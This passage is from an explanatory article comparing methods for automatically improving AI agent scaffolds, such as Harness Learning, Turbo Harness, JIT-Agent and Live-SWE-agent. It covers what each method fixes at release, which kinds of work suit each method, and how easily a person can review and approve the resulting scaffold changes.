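On both unseen benchmarks, building on earlier revisions beat the best of 80 independent attempts. El and colleagues had found little benefit from building on earlier designs in Meta Agent Search, whose designer had no training in designing agents. But the proposer is fixed, so its gains accumulate without making it better at proposing further revisions.

The method needs questions with known answers for each new kind of task, so it is closer to a short offline search than to an assistant that adapts while it works. Developers can freeze the scaffold once the rounds are over.

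### Which arrangement suits which work?

| Arrangement | Fixed at release | What still changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline search | The whole scaffold | Nothing in the scaffold |
| Live-SWE-agent | The main loop and the instructions | Tools, during each task |
| Turbo Harness | The global scaffold, the playbook and the editor | A patch for each task |
| JIT-Agent, static | The generator and the four-module structure | The whole scaffold, for each task |
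| JIT-Agent, streaming | The same | The scaffold for each task and the bank of earlier ones |
| Harness Learning | The proposer and the task-solving model | The scaffold, over several rounds for each new kind of task |

Offline search best suits a company with many similar tasks, which can spread the cost over them and collect representative examples. *JIT-Agent* itself calls offline search powerful when the work is stable and uniform. If the tasks vary within a known range, such as bugs from a fixed set of projects, Turbo Harness can add to the gain. It was tested on bugs from the same projects as its training bugs, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform on new projects.

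Unusual tasks may have no representative examples to search on. If the model is strong, Live-SWE-agent is the simplest choice for these tasks. JIT-Agent makes more sense for an organisation that handles many different kinds of work with a cheap model, because training the generator is a large fixed cost that is justified only by heavy use. Harness Learning suits a new kind of task that will recur, if someone can supply graded examples.

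Where a person has to approve changes, Harness Learning is the easiest of the three trained systems to use, because it can produce a single final scaffold to review. Turbo Harness and JIT-Agent write new code for each task, so reviewers could approve the editor or generator and its limits, but they couldn't read every scaffold before use. As a compromise, the Turbo Harness editor might choose from a short list of approved patches instead of writing its own. The Terminal-Bench playbook has six strategies, so such a list would be manageable to review, but the restriction would probably reduce the gain.
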